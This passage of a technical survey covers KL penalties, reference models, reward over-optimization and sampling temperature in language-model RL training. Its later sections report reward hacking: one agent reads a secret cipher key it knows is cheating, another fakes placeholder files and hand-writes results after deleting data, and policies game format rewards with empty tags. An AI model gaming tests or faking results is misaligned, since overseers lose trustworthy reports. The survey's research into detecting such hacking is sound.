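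The best β also rose to 1 with the stronger, compatible references, probably because a large β makes the policy mostly copy the reference's preferences. At the DPO optimum, the policy's log-odds between two responses equal the reference's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β, so a large β makes the reward term small. Zephyr's model finished at 20.25, just below its Mistral reference, so much of the gain may come from imitation. In that case the reference does anchor the policy to good behaviour, but only because the researchers picked a reference that was better than the starting model.

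### Training without a reference

Two methods from 2024, ORPO and SimPO, train without a reference model, which leaves one less model to run and keep in memory. This also removes the mismatch described above, in which the ratios rank a pair correctly while the policy still favours the worse response. Both methods need something in the reference's place, so ORPO adds ordinary training on the chosen responses and SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length.

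Liu and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by removing the reference from the DPO loss and adding nothing. They proved that this is equivalent to maximising

E[r(y)] + β · H(policy)

where H is the entropy. Over a finite set of responses, entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. A "reference-free" objective of this kind therefore still has a reference, one that considers every string of tokens equally likely.

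They also tried an intermediate version in which the reference was the probability the starting model gives a response when it isn't shown the prompt. This measures whether the response is normal text, but not whether it answers the question.

| Training of Zephyr's starting model | AlpacaEval 2 score | Average length | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.57 | 205 | – |
| DPO | 16.25 | 359 | 0.01 |
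| Reference that ignores the prompt | 13.63 | 389 | 0.01 |
| No reference | 12.84 | 745 | 100 |

Without a reference, responses grew to twice the length of DPO's. A reference with no access to the question prevented most of that growth. This fits the 2019 result that the KL penalty kept text readable while a plain entropy bonus did not. In both cases, the reference was useful because it captured what normal text looks like.

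The comparison with the published methods depends on β. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2 in a comparable setting, ahead of the released Zephyr at 13.42 but behind DPO with β = 0.01 at 16.25. The apparent advantage of dropping the reference was therefore partly an advantage over an untuned default. Still, ORPO did beat DPO as people were using it, and without a reference. Some form of regularization seems necessary, but a frozen copy of the starting model is only one way to provide it.

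### Moving the reference

In the earlier example, a response with a reward of 1 and a probability of one in a million under the reference reached only about 2% at β = 0.1. Suppose the trainer makes that policy the new reference and continues with the same reward and the same β. The formula multiplies the odds by exp(10) again, and the response reaches 99.8%. If the response exploits the reward model, a single reset has removed the protection against it.

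The general rule is simple. Each round multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), so after i rounds the optimum is

original reference · exp(i · r/β) / Z

This is the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/i. With enough resets, the penalty puts no limit on the total drift and only slows it down. (The rule applies only loosely to *Safe RLHF*, because Dai and colleagues collected new data and retrained their reward and cost models between rounds.)

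If a fixed reference prevents over-optimization, resetting the reference should make over-optimization worse. Ackermann and colleagues found the opposite on one task. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a gold reward model as the judge, and replaced the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the human-written one. It includes TR-DPO, a version of DPO that also updates its reference during training.

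| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| TR-DPO, moving reference | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets added 8 to 16 points in three of the four cases. If their only effect were to weaken the penalty, a smaller β should have worked just as well. Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of β values with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and none matched the resets.

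Their explanation is based on how training proceeded after a reset. At first, the gradient jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient began to shrink, and the policy then moved into a flatter region, where small random changes to its parameters reduced the reward less. The reward model's error on the policy's current responses fell at the same time, so the next round started with a more accurate reward. Training therefore has to continue for some time after the reward stops improving, and resets need many more gradient steps than ordinary training.

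Flatness and reward accuracy moved together in the one training run where both were measured, but that doesn't establish that one caused the other. TR-DPO gained almost nothing over DPO, and Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit. Lee and colleagues found that TR-DPO drifted further than necessary for the performance it gained.

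Resets also didn't consistently help on general instructions. Compared with a fixed reference and a tuned β, they raised the win rate by 0.5 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but lowered it by 0.5 points for the 1.5-billion model and 3.6 points for the 3-billion model. The summarization result is large enough to show that a fixed reference isn't always the better protection against a flawed reward, but not that resets generally are.

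The flat-region argument is an after-the-fact justification. An earlier team introduced reference resets in 2025 to keep training from stalling. The KL term grows as the policy drifts and can dominate the reward, so the team reset the reference when the reward stagnated.

### Stability or good behaviour

The InstructGPT team came closest to directly testing whether keeping a model close to its reference preserves the reference's good qualities. Preference training had made their models worse at some standard tasks, including reading comprehension. In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they used the original pretrained model as the reference, since it still had the lost abilities, and raised the penalty coefficient β as high as 2, 100 times their default. The abilities did not fully return, even though the penalty was strong enough to cause a large drop in reward. Mixing pretraining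 text into the updates restored them.

A probable reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on the prompts used in training, which here were customers' requests. It has no direct effect on how the policy answers other prompts. Likewise, if dangerous requests never appear among the training prompts, the penalty would do little to keep the policy refusing them, even if the reference refuses them.

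Moving away from a demonstration-trained model also had mixed effects on behaviour. The largest InstructGPT model trained with PPO gave truthful and informative answers to 75% of a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 27% for a demonstration-trained model of the same size. But it had become better at following instructions in general, including harmful ones. When told to use maximally offensive language, it had an average toxicity score of 0.43, compared with 0.26 for the demonstration-trained model. Keeping it closer to the starting model might have limited the rise in toxicity, but would probably also have reduced the gain in truthful and informative answers.

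The evidence supports using a reference mainly because it stabilizes training. Models degenerated or wrote at great length when the constraint keeping them close to the reference was too weak or missing, and even a reference that ignored the prompt helped. None of the experiments with DPO or reference resets measured harmful behaviour, so they can't show that a fixed reference protects against it. Whether staying close to the reference is safe depends on how it behaves on the training prompts, and most teams used the model they already had as the reference.

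## Why reasoning training dropped the KL penalty

A frozen reference model takes up memory, and scoring every response with it takes time. In the first half of 2025, several teams building on DeepSeek's reasoning models removed the reference model and the KL penalty with it. Most gave an argument for doing so, but few reported an experiment.

### Four removals in 2025

The best-supported removal came from StepFun, a Chinese AI company, and Tsinghua University. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on math and reasoning problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they tried a KL penalty in the reward, a KL penalty in the loss, and neither. Training with neither gave the highest average accuracy on two math benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions, and responses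 grew longest. They published only curves, without final scores, so it is hard to tell how large the advantage was. Training without the penalty also did better in a second comparison, on a Llama 3.1 model, but that comparison varied another PPO setting too.

The reasons for dropping KL penalties were practical. The penalties slowed learning, used computation and added a setting to tune. They may also have been easier to give up because the training setup used each batch of responses for exactly one update, so the policy never learned from an older version's samples.

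*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua, argues that ordinary preference training tries to change a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to reason at length can move a long way, "thus this restriction is not necessary". The conclusion doesn't quite follow. If reasoning models drift far, a strong penalty would get in the way, but some of the drift may still be useless or harmful. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition, from 30% to 50%. The paper's results table attributes that gain to five changes, which don't include removing the KL penalty.

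The French AI company Mistral combined the drift argument with one about computation. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the report on its first reasoning model, said that under GRPO the policy "diverges substantially regardless", so a reference model wasn't worth the computation. It later said that a KL penalty "primarily hinders training". These claims are in some tension, because a penalty too weak to hold the policy back shouldn't hinder training much, although it could slow the drift without preventing it. The report gave no figures for either claim, and for the second it cited DAPO, which hadn't tested it.

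*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a corrected version of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, gives the reason that best fits the penalty's history. (This Liu team is not one of those in earlier sections.) They argued that a rule that compares a final answer with the correct one, unlike a reward model, stays accurate as the policy drifts, so the penalty isn't needed to keep the reward valid. They added that removing the penalty saves memory and computation and, citing Open-Reasoner-Zero, that it could improve results.

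The KL penalty was also originally meant to keep responses varied and readable, so the reasoning teams had to find other ways to do both. In early experiments, Rastogi and colleagues often saw responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, so they translated a tenth of their problems into other languages and added a reward of 0.1 for responses that stayed in the language of the question.

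To keep the model's outputs varied, Yu and colleagues loosened PPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its update stops, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. They raised the upper limit to 28%, which kept the policy's entropy from collapsing. Mistral's team also raised the upper limit.

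Other teams dropped the KL penalty without a theoretical argument. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and math problems, omitted it because the policy and reference models together did not fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs. *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long responses, followed DAPO in removing the penalty and also adopted other parts of its recipe.

### What other comparisons found

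By May 2025, projects differed on whether to keep the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, lists five projects besides Skywork-OR1 that trained without it and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and also improved substantially. The Skywork-OR1 team ran an ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model, as it is designed to do, so the KL divergence soon fell towards zero and the AIME score levelled off.

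Reasoning training dropped the KL penalty partly because its responses are long. PPO applies the penalty to each token, so it adds up over the response and, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out, may indirectly penalise length. Suppose the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token. A 300-token chat answer then has a divergence of 3 nats, which lowers the reward by 0.06 points at InstructGPT's β of 0.02. At the same drift per token, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning has a divergence of 100 nats and loses 2 points, twice the reward for a correct answer. GRPO averages the penalty over the tokens of each response, so it doesn't penalise length, at least not in this way.

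Longer responses aren't always better, though. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) describes GRPO training for machine translation. Without the penalty, responses first shrank and then grew longer, but most of the gain in translation quality came before they grew. In that task, the penalty restrained length with little loss of quality.

Two experiments on images and video gave conflicting results on whether the KL penalty stabilizes training. In one, *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), lowering the penalty's weight, β, from 0.04 to 0.001 raised three of four scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points and lowered the fourth by 0.6. The run with the stronger penalty was also less stable, producing very long and often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps. The very large updates that GRPO's k3 estimator sometimes causes might be responsible, but the experiment didn't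 isolate the cause.

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by contrast, removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. At that strength, even 1,000 nats of drift would lower the reward by only 0.1 points, so the penalty hardly changes which policy is best. It probably helped by steadying the updates during training. That benefit to numerical stability is little evidence for keeping the policy close to its starting behaviour.

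### How hard verifiable rewards are to exploit

The argument behind Dr. GRPO depends on the checker being right about whatever outputs the policy produces. This is close to true for math problems with a single numerical answer, but much less true for tasks where a program has to decide whether an agent did its job.

*TMax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) offers unusually good data on this. The team, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used a language model to generate about 14,600 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. Each task had an automatic test. A second language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, audited the tasks and flagged 76% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 11% as leaving the answer where the agent could find it. It found no problem in only 8%.

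The team had the auditor repair most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of command-line tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.8% after training on the original tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones. The team thinks the repairs left the policy fewer shortcuts. Policies didn't necessarily exploit the weak tests, and the percentages rest on one model's judgment. Still, a reward can be technically verifiable and easy to exploit.

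In the visual-spatial experiments, the reward covered the format of a response as well as its answer. The policy sometimes exploited this simply by leaving the reasoning section empty, which still satisfied the format. After a reward for length was added, some responses just contained extra pairs of empty tags.

Some developers still give the older reason for the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a language model to assist with peer review, kept a penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 "to prevent over-optimization". Ackermann and colleagues found that the penalty helped when the reward came from a fallible judge but not when it came from a program check. The choice should therefore depend on how good the reward is, and the rewards for many agent tasks are probably fallible too.

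### Agents and collapsing runs

Developers of agents nonetheless kept removing the KL penalty. According to the RLHF Book lecture on regularization, the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement". The lecture also reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model.

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the TMax paper, gives a more informative account of TMax in his lecture. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the team knowingly gave up some stability for higher reward and set β = 0. The paper lists that setting without reporting the comparison, so there are no published numbers for weighing the two effects.

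Ivison and colleagues' training runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. An agent can use a tool up to 64 times in one response, and the lecture reports that instability grew beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. They dealt with the collapses in other ways. They sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, calculated the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, and made the agent's isolated environments more reliable. To their surprise, more reliable environments could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

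The recipe also limits drift, but from a different model.

### Limiting drift from the sampler

Large training systems usually use inference software to write responses as fast as possible and separate training software to compute the updates. Both programs load the same parameters, but they carry out and round the arithmetic differently, so they can assign clearly different probabilities to the same token. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for its TRL training library, explains that the trainer therefore computes updates as if the current policy wrote the responses, when in effect a slightly different policy did.

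Delay adds to the mismatch. To keep the hardware busy, the TMax system lets samples be up to four updates old, and Mistral's system sends new parameters to the inference software partway through a response.

The errors look tiny for one token but can become large over a response. If the training software gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the inference software did, it would make a 10,000-token response about 22,000 times more likely. In practice, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a few large ones can dominate an update.

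IcePop is one remedy. Hugging Face documents it under the name masked importance sampling, and in its token-by-token form it works as follows.

1. The inference software writes a response and records the probability q that it gave each token.
2. The training software, with the same parameters, calculates its own probability p for each of those tokens.
3. The trainer computes the ratio p/q, which would be 1 if the programs agreed.
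4. If the ratio lies between two bounds, for which the documentation's example uses 0.5 and 2, the trainer multiplies the token's update by the ratio. A token that the inference software produced too often then counts for less, and one that it produced too rarely counts for more.
5. If the ratio is outside the bounds, the token contributes nothing to the update.

A milder variant, truncated importance sampling, caps the ratio at the bounds and keeps the token.

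TMax uses another method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), which replaces the ratio with a measure that behaves better for rare tokens. DPPO treats each position as a choice between the token the model wrote and everything else. The total variation distance between two such distributions is |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities they assign to the written token. TMax ignored tokens for which this distance exceeded 0.1, a rule that can disagree with one based on the ratio.

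| q (inference) | p (training) | p/q | Ratio rule, 0.5 to 2 | \|p − q\| | DPPO rule, up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | keeps | 0.05 | keeps |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 4 | drops | 0.0003 | keeps |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 | keeps | 0.2 | drops |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | drops | 0.2 | drops |

In the second row, both programs assign the token a very low probability, and a difference of 0.0003 hardly affects what the model writes. The ratio is large only because both numbers are small. In the third row, the ratio looks harmless, although the two probabilities differ by about 0.2. In early trials, Ivison and colleagues found training with DPPO more stable than with GRPO.

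These limits replaced the KL penalty as a way to stabilise training. They can't preserve earlier behaviour, because the model they compare against changes along with the policy. A policy that has learned to exploit a faulty test also stays within these limits, as long as the two programs assign the exploit similar probabilities.

For Qwen 3.5, calculating the last layer in 32-bit numbers greatly reduced the largest disagreements between the two programs. Qwen 3 didn't have large disagreements in the first place. The problem therefore depends on number formats and model versions and has little to do with behaviour, so it is not the problem the reference model was there to solve.

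### Whether the penalty preserved skills

Reports from 2025 mostly found that removing the KL penalty did not damage a model's other abilities, as it should have if the penalty had been protecting them. Mistral trained a model on text alone, without the penalty, and compared its abilities before and after. Hu and colleagues made the same comparison for their 32-billion-parameter model, using two tests of general knowledge.

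| Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Magistral Medium, using software functions | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| Magistral Medium, following instructions | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, MMLU | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, MMLU-Pro | 55.1 | 74.4 |

Magistral also kept its performance on most tests that involve images, and gained 12 points on one of them. The abilities tested in these comparisons survived without a penalty, but none of the comparisons includes a run with one, so they can't show what it would have added. The large gain on MMLU-Pro shouldn't count as evidence of preservation, since reasoning practice probably helps directly with its questions.

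*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), summarised in the RLHF Book lecture, offers an explanation. The paper measured how much models forgot of older tasks after training on a new one. A curve based on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Developers can therefore estimate how much a model has forgotten without testing it on the old tasks.

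Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning at the same level of success on the new task, and the study traced the difference to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own responses. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly 10% of the time, 9% by method A and 1% by method B. Reinforcement learning rewards both methods, but most of the rewarded responses use A, so the trained policy mostly uses A. If it ends up always correct, with A in at least 90% of its answers, its KL divergence from the original is between 2.3 and 2.4 nats. Supervised training on solutions that someone else wrote with method B can make the model equally accurate, but with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats.

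The lecture cites a more extreme case from *SFT memorizes, RL generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to navigate with one set of direction words and tested it with another. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on the new words from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%.

This can be true even if, as the argument for removing the penalty held, reasoning models move far from the starting model whatever one does. *RL's Razor* is about which of several successful policies training reaches, and even the nearest may still be far away. Small changes to each token can also add up to a large total divergence over a long response.

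The study strongly supports KL as a measure of forgetting, but it gives much weaker support to the KL penalty as a way of preventing it. A penalty also reduces what the policy learns, and a correlation between runs doesn't guarantee that forcing the divergence down will reduce forgetting by the amount the curve predicts. In InstructGPT, even a very strong penalty towards the original pretrained model didn't fully restore the lost abilities.

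*RL's Razor* measured KL(reference ‖ policy), whereas the standard penalty limits the reverse, KL(policy ‖ reference). Because of the gradient error described earlier, GRPO's k3 penalty actually limits KL(reference ‖ policy). If the relationship in *RL's Razor* is causal, GRPO's penalty may preserve skills better than the standard one, although it is weaker against rare exploits.

### What the removals did not measure

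A model can keep its benchmark skills and still behave worse. The evaluations in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, *DAPO* and *Magistral* cover mathematics, science, code, general knowledge, instruction following, tool use and images. None of them measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its user, with or without the penalty. These papers therefore support removing the penalty as a way to get better reasoning with less compute, but they don't show how removing it affects safety.

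Removing the KL penalty from math training might not change how the model answers a request for help with a crime, because the penalty acts only on the training prompts. But *RL's Razor* found that drift on the new task predicts losses on other tasks, so the model could also become less likely to refuse such requests.

Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of reward hacking in what they call a light check of their 9-billion-parameter model's test runs. In one, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It noted in its reasoning, "My current solution cheats by accessing feal_key directly", and that it needed to fix this, but then decided that the instructions didn't forbid it. In the other, the agent accidentally deleted the financial documents it was supposed to process. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote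 the expected results by hand, reasoning that the test would probably check only the final state.

Both attempts scored zero, so the tests caught them. The attempts came from a model trained at β = 0, and the team didn't report the same check for a model trained with a small penalty. The two cases therefore can't show whether removing the penalty made such behaviour more likely.

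## Sampling temperature in training and in safety tests

A light check of a model's behaviour can miss occasional misconduct, and how much it misses depends partly on the sampling temperature, T. Temperature also affects training, because a policy learns only from the responses it generates. Early preference training used temperatures below 1 because they produced better text. Many later recipes for reasoning models use 1 or above to keep responses varied.

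Dividing the logits by T is the same as raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

new probability = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T), with the sum over all tokens

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the formula gives the following.

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
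| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1.2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

At temperature 0, the limit as T shrinks, the model always takes its most likely token. The changes at 0.7 that look mild for a single token multiply over a response. The third token becomes about half as likely, so a response that needs ten such choices becomes about 500 times rarer. Temperature therefore affects rare responses much more than typical ones.

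### Better text in the early papers

Ziegler and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for story continuations and Reddit summaries, and 0.5 for news summaries. They built the temperature into the starting model's logits, so all later sampling and training could run at a nominal temperature of 1. This also made the reference model's output less varied than GPT-2's.

The three-token example shows roughly how large this effect is. If the reference has a temperature of 0.5, a policy that returns to the original probabilities drifts by 0.12 nats per token. Over a 75-token news summary, the longest the team allowed, that adds up to about 9 nats. At their β of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.9 points, almost one standard deviation of the reward. Real text would give a different figure, but the KL penalty, which the team valued partly for keeping output varied, still discouraged the policy from regaining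 variety that the low temperature had removed.

In their final human evaluations, Stiennon and colleagues sampled from every model at temperature 0, which they found "performed better" than higher temperatures or nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold. Their labelers had seen more varied text when comparing samples for the training data. Some of those comparisons were between two high-temperature samples from the same policy, and these were so hard to judge that even the researchers agreed with one another only about 65% of the time.

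The headline results therefore describe one greedy summary per post. This is a sensible way to show what a summariser can do, but it gives little information about the summariser's worst output. Sampling from the same policy at temperature 1 would produce a different and probably worse mix of summaries. Neither team presented its temperature as a safeguard.

### Matching the samples to the update

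One argument for temperature 1 in training is that the update is calculated as if the sampled responses came from the same policy whose log-probabilities it adjusts. If the trainer samples at 0.7 but calculates log-probabilities at 1, the responses come from a different distribution than the one being adjusted.

Suppose that only the third token in the example is correct, with a reward of 1, and the trainer subtracts the average reward, as GRPO does. With matching temperatures, the average push on that token's logit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With samples drawn at temperature 0.7, it is 0.053 × 0.947, or about 0.05. The policy still learns the rare correct answer, but at little more than half the speed.

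*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA recipe for training reasoning models. The researchers make exactly one update per batch, so that the policy being updated is always the one that wrote the responses, and they credit this with stable training and less loss of entropy. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95 when training on human preferences, and at a temperature of 1 when training on software engineering. At 0.6, the sampling and updated policies match exactly only if the update code applies the same temperature and nucleus threshold.

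That is possible, because matching requires consistency and does not require any particular number. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Look Inward to Explore Outward*, store the temperature behind each token and apply it again when they calculate the update. Ziegler's team got the same consistency by changing the logits at the start. Temperature 1 is just the case in which nobody has to remember to do this, which makes the argument for it partly one of convenience. (Even at temperature 1, differences between inference and training software can spoil the match.)

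### Keeping something to learn from

The other argument is about exploration. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of responses to one prompt, so the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response is correct. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025; not one of the Liu teams in earlier sections) measured how often this happens, in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. The table shows the share of training prompts that three Qwen2.5 models answered correctly every time after training with the DAPO recipe. Before training, the share was 0% for all three.

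| Model size | T = 1.0 | T = 1.1 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8.7% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| 7B | 21.3% | 15.5% | 5.5% |
| 32B | 74.8% | 62.1% | 34.8% |

At temperature 1, three-quarters of the prompts no longer provided a training signal for the largest model. A slightly higher temperature made the model produce some mistakes again, which restored a training signal. The best temperature should therefore depend on how capable the model is and how long it has trained.

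Liu and colleagues turned this into a method that starts each prompt at temperature 1 and raises it every time the policy gets all the answers right. For the 7B model, the step was 0.05 and the maximum was 1.4. Average accuracy on four math benchmarks rose from 41.8% to 42.8% for the 7B model and from 30.7% to 31.9% for the 3B model. But a simpler way to use the leftover prompts, giving all-correct groups a small positive advantage, did at least as well for the 3B model, reaching 32.1%. The team also warned against large temperature increases, which move the samples too far from the policy's normal behaviour.

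### Ablations that disagree

Wang and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. Higher temperatures gave better accuracy but could make training unstable, with entropy growing out of control. They report these results as curves, without final scores. They attribute the better accuracy to the very large number of possible responses in code, which makes it useful for a policy with a limited number of attempts to spread them out.

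Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and it reached 51.2% accuracy at a temperature of 0.6 but only 36.5% at 1.0. They were testing whether good exploration strengthens activity inside the network, not looking for the best temperature, and they chose 1.0 as the deliberately noisy condition.

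Three other papers report training small models on math at several fixed temperatures, mainly as baselines for methods that vary the temperature. They are one by Zhou and colleagues, *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), and *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026). Each row below shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several benchmarks except for the GSM8K result. Scores are comparable only within a row.

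| Experiment | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3B, GSM8K | 51.2 | – | 36.5 | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 1.7B | 27.7 | – | 28.9 | 29.4 | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, 4B | 37.6 | – | 38.5 | 39.6 | – |
| Zhuang and colleagues, 1.5B | – | – | 23.1 | 24.6 | – |
| Dang and colleagues, 1.5B | – | 42.0 | – | 41.6 | 42.6 |

Apart from the GSM8K result, the differences are small. AIME 2024, one of Dang and colleagues' benchmarks, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and their three scores are effectively equal. Zhou and colleagues' results are more convincing because accuracy rises with temperature for both model sizes.

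The GSM8K gap of almost 15 points needs a different explanation, possibly the training setup. Zhang and colleagues cut responses off at 200 tokens and sampled four per question. Suppose that at temperature 1 each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the solution. Over 200 tokens, such errors would ruin 18% of responses. At temperature 0.6, the chance per token would fall to about 0.001%, and errors would ruin 0.2% of responses. With four samples, a few of these errors can easily hide which line of reasoning was better, and a rambling response may be cut off before it reaches an answer.

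By the same formula, a useful but unusual step also becomes about 100 times rarer at 0.6. Lower temperatures should help when slips are the main problem, and higher ones when the policy still has to find better approaches. This fits the results, but it remains a conjecture because none of these teams varied response length, group size and temperature together.

Short trials may also fail to identify the best temperature for a particular model. Zhuang and colleagues point out that a temperature that looks best early in training can lead to collapse later, and that two temperatures with similar early results can produce different results later on.

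### Learned and mixed temperatures

If no fixed value suits every model and stage, the temperature could be adjusted during training. Dang and colleagues do this by choosing among ten temperatures between 0.6 and 1.5, which requires no extra samples. Their method relies on the fact that each response has a temperature at which the policy would be most likely to write it. That temperature is low for a response made of obvious choices and higher for one with several unusual choices. When a response has a positive advantage, the method makes temperatures that favour it more likely to be used in later steps, and when the advantage is negative, less likely.

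The learned temperature began near 1.3 and fell gradually, and average accuracy reached 44.5%, about 2 points higher than with the best fixed temperature. But accuracy also depended on the method's own settings. When it always took the highest-rated temperature instead of sampling among the good ones, accuracy was 40.9%, lower than at any of the fixed temperatures. Zhou and colleagues found that the method did worse on their two models than a fixed temperature of 1.2.

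Their own method chooses a temperature for every token. A small added network reads the model's internal state, decides whether to change the temperature and, if so, picks a new value. These choices are rewarded with the same score as the text. The network learned to use higher temperatures in uncertain stretches of reasoning and lower ones for arithmetic and final answers. Average accuracy was 30.5% for the smaller model and 40.9% for the larger, both just over 1 percentage point higher than with a fixed temperature of 1.2.

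Zhuang and colleagues use a simpler rule that sets a high temperature where the model is uncertain about the next token and a low one elsewhere. This raised average accuracy from 24.6%, at a fixed temperature of 1.2, to 26.7%. But on AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 53% to 41%.

In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample some responses to each prompt at a low temperature and the rest at a high one. The policy learns only from the high-temperature responses, and the low-temperature ones count only toward the baseline. If four of eight low-temperature responses and six of eight high-temperature ones are correct, the average reward is 0.625 for the whole group and 0.75 for the high-temperature half, so the high-temperature responses get an average advantage of 0.125 before rescaling. Their average advantage would be negative if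 they had earned a lower average reward than the low-temperature responses.

With a 32-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 70.2% on six math benchmarks, against 68.6% for the best competing method. It also gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities change most with temperature, so mixing temperatures may account for only part of the gain.

### What one setting hides in a safety test

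All of these comparisons score correct answers or completed tasks, for which average performance is a reasonable measure. A safety test often has to detect a rare but harmful response, and testing at only one decoding setting can miss it completely.

Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses a dangerous request, and the model refuses 99% of the time at temperature 1. The model is the same in every row below.

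| Decoding setting | Chance of a harmful response per sample | Chance of at least one in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 0.05% | 5% |
| Temperature 1 | 1% | 63% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 2.1% | 88% |
| Temperature 1, nucleus threshold 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding never produces the harmful response, however often the tester repeats the test. Nucleus sampling also excludes it here, because the refusal alone passes the 95% threshold. A developer who tests with either setting and then lets users sample at temperature 1 would report a perfect score for a model that fails once in 100 requests.

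Greedy decoding can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model has a 40% chance of starting to comply and a 30% chance of starting each of two refusals, it refuses 60% of the time when sampled. But under greedy decoding it always complies, because the probability of refusing is split between two openings.

Dang and colleagues tested their starting model on math problems at temperature 1. It solved 39.1% of them in one attempt and 57.8% in at least one of eight. If an unwanted behaviour appeared at the same rates, a safety test with one sample per prompt would miss about a third of the prompts on which eight samples would reveal it.

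Small changes in temperature matter too. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, the 32B model had a perfect record on 74.8% of prompts at temperature 1 and on 34.8% at 1.2, so at least 40% of the prompts went from no errors to one or more. Refusals may be more or less stable than math answers, so these figures don't predict how often a refusal would fail, but they do show that a model with a perfect record on a prompt at one temperature can make errors at a slightly higher one.

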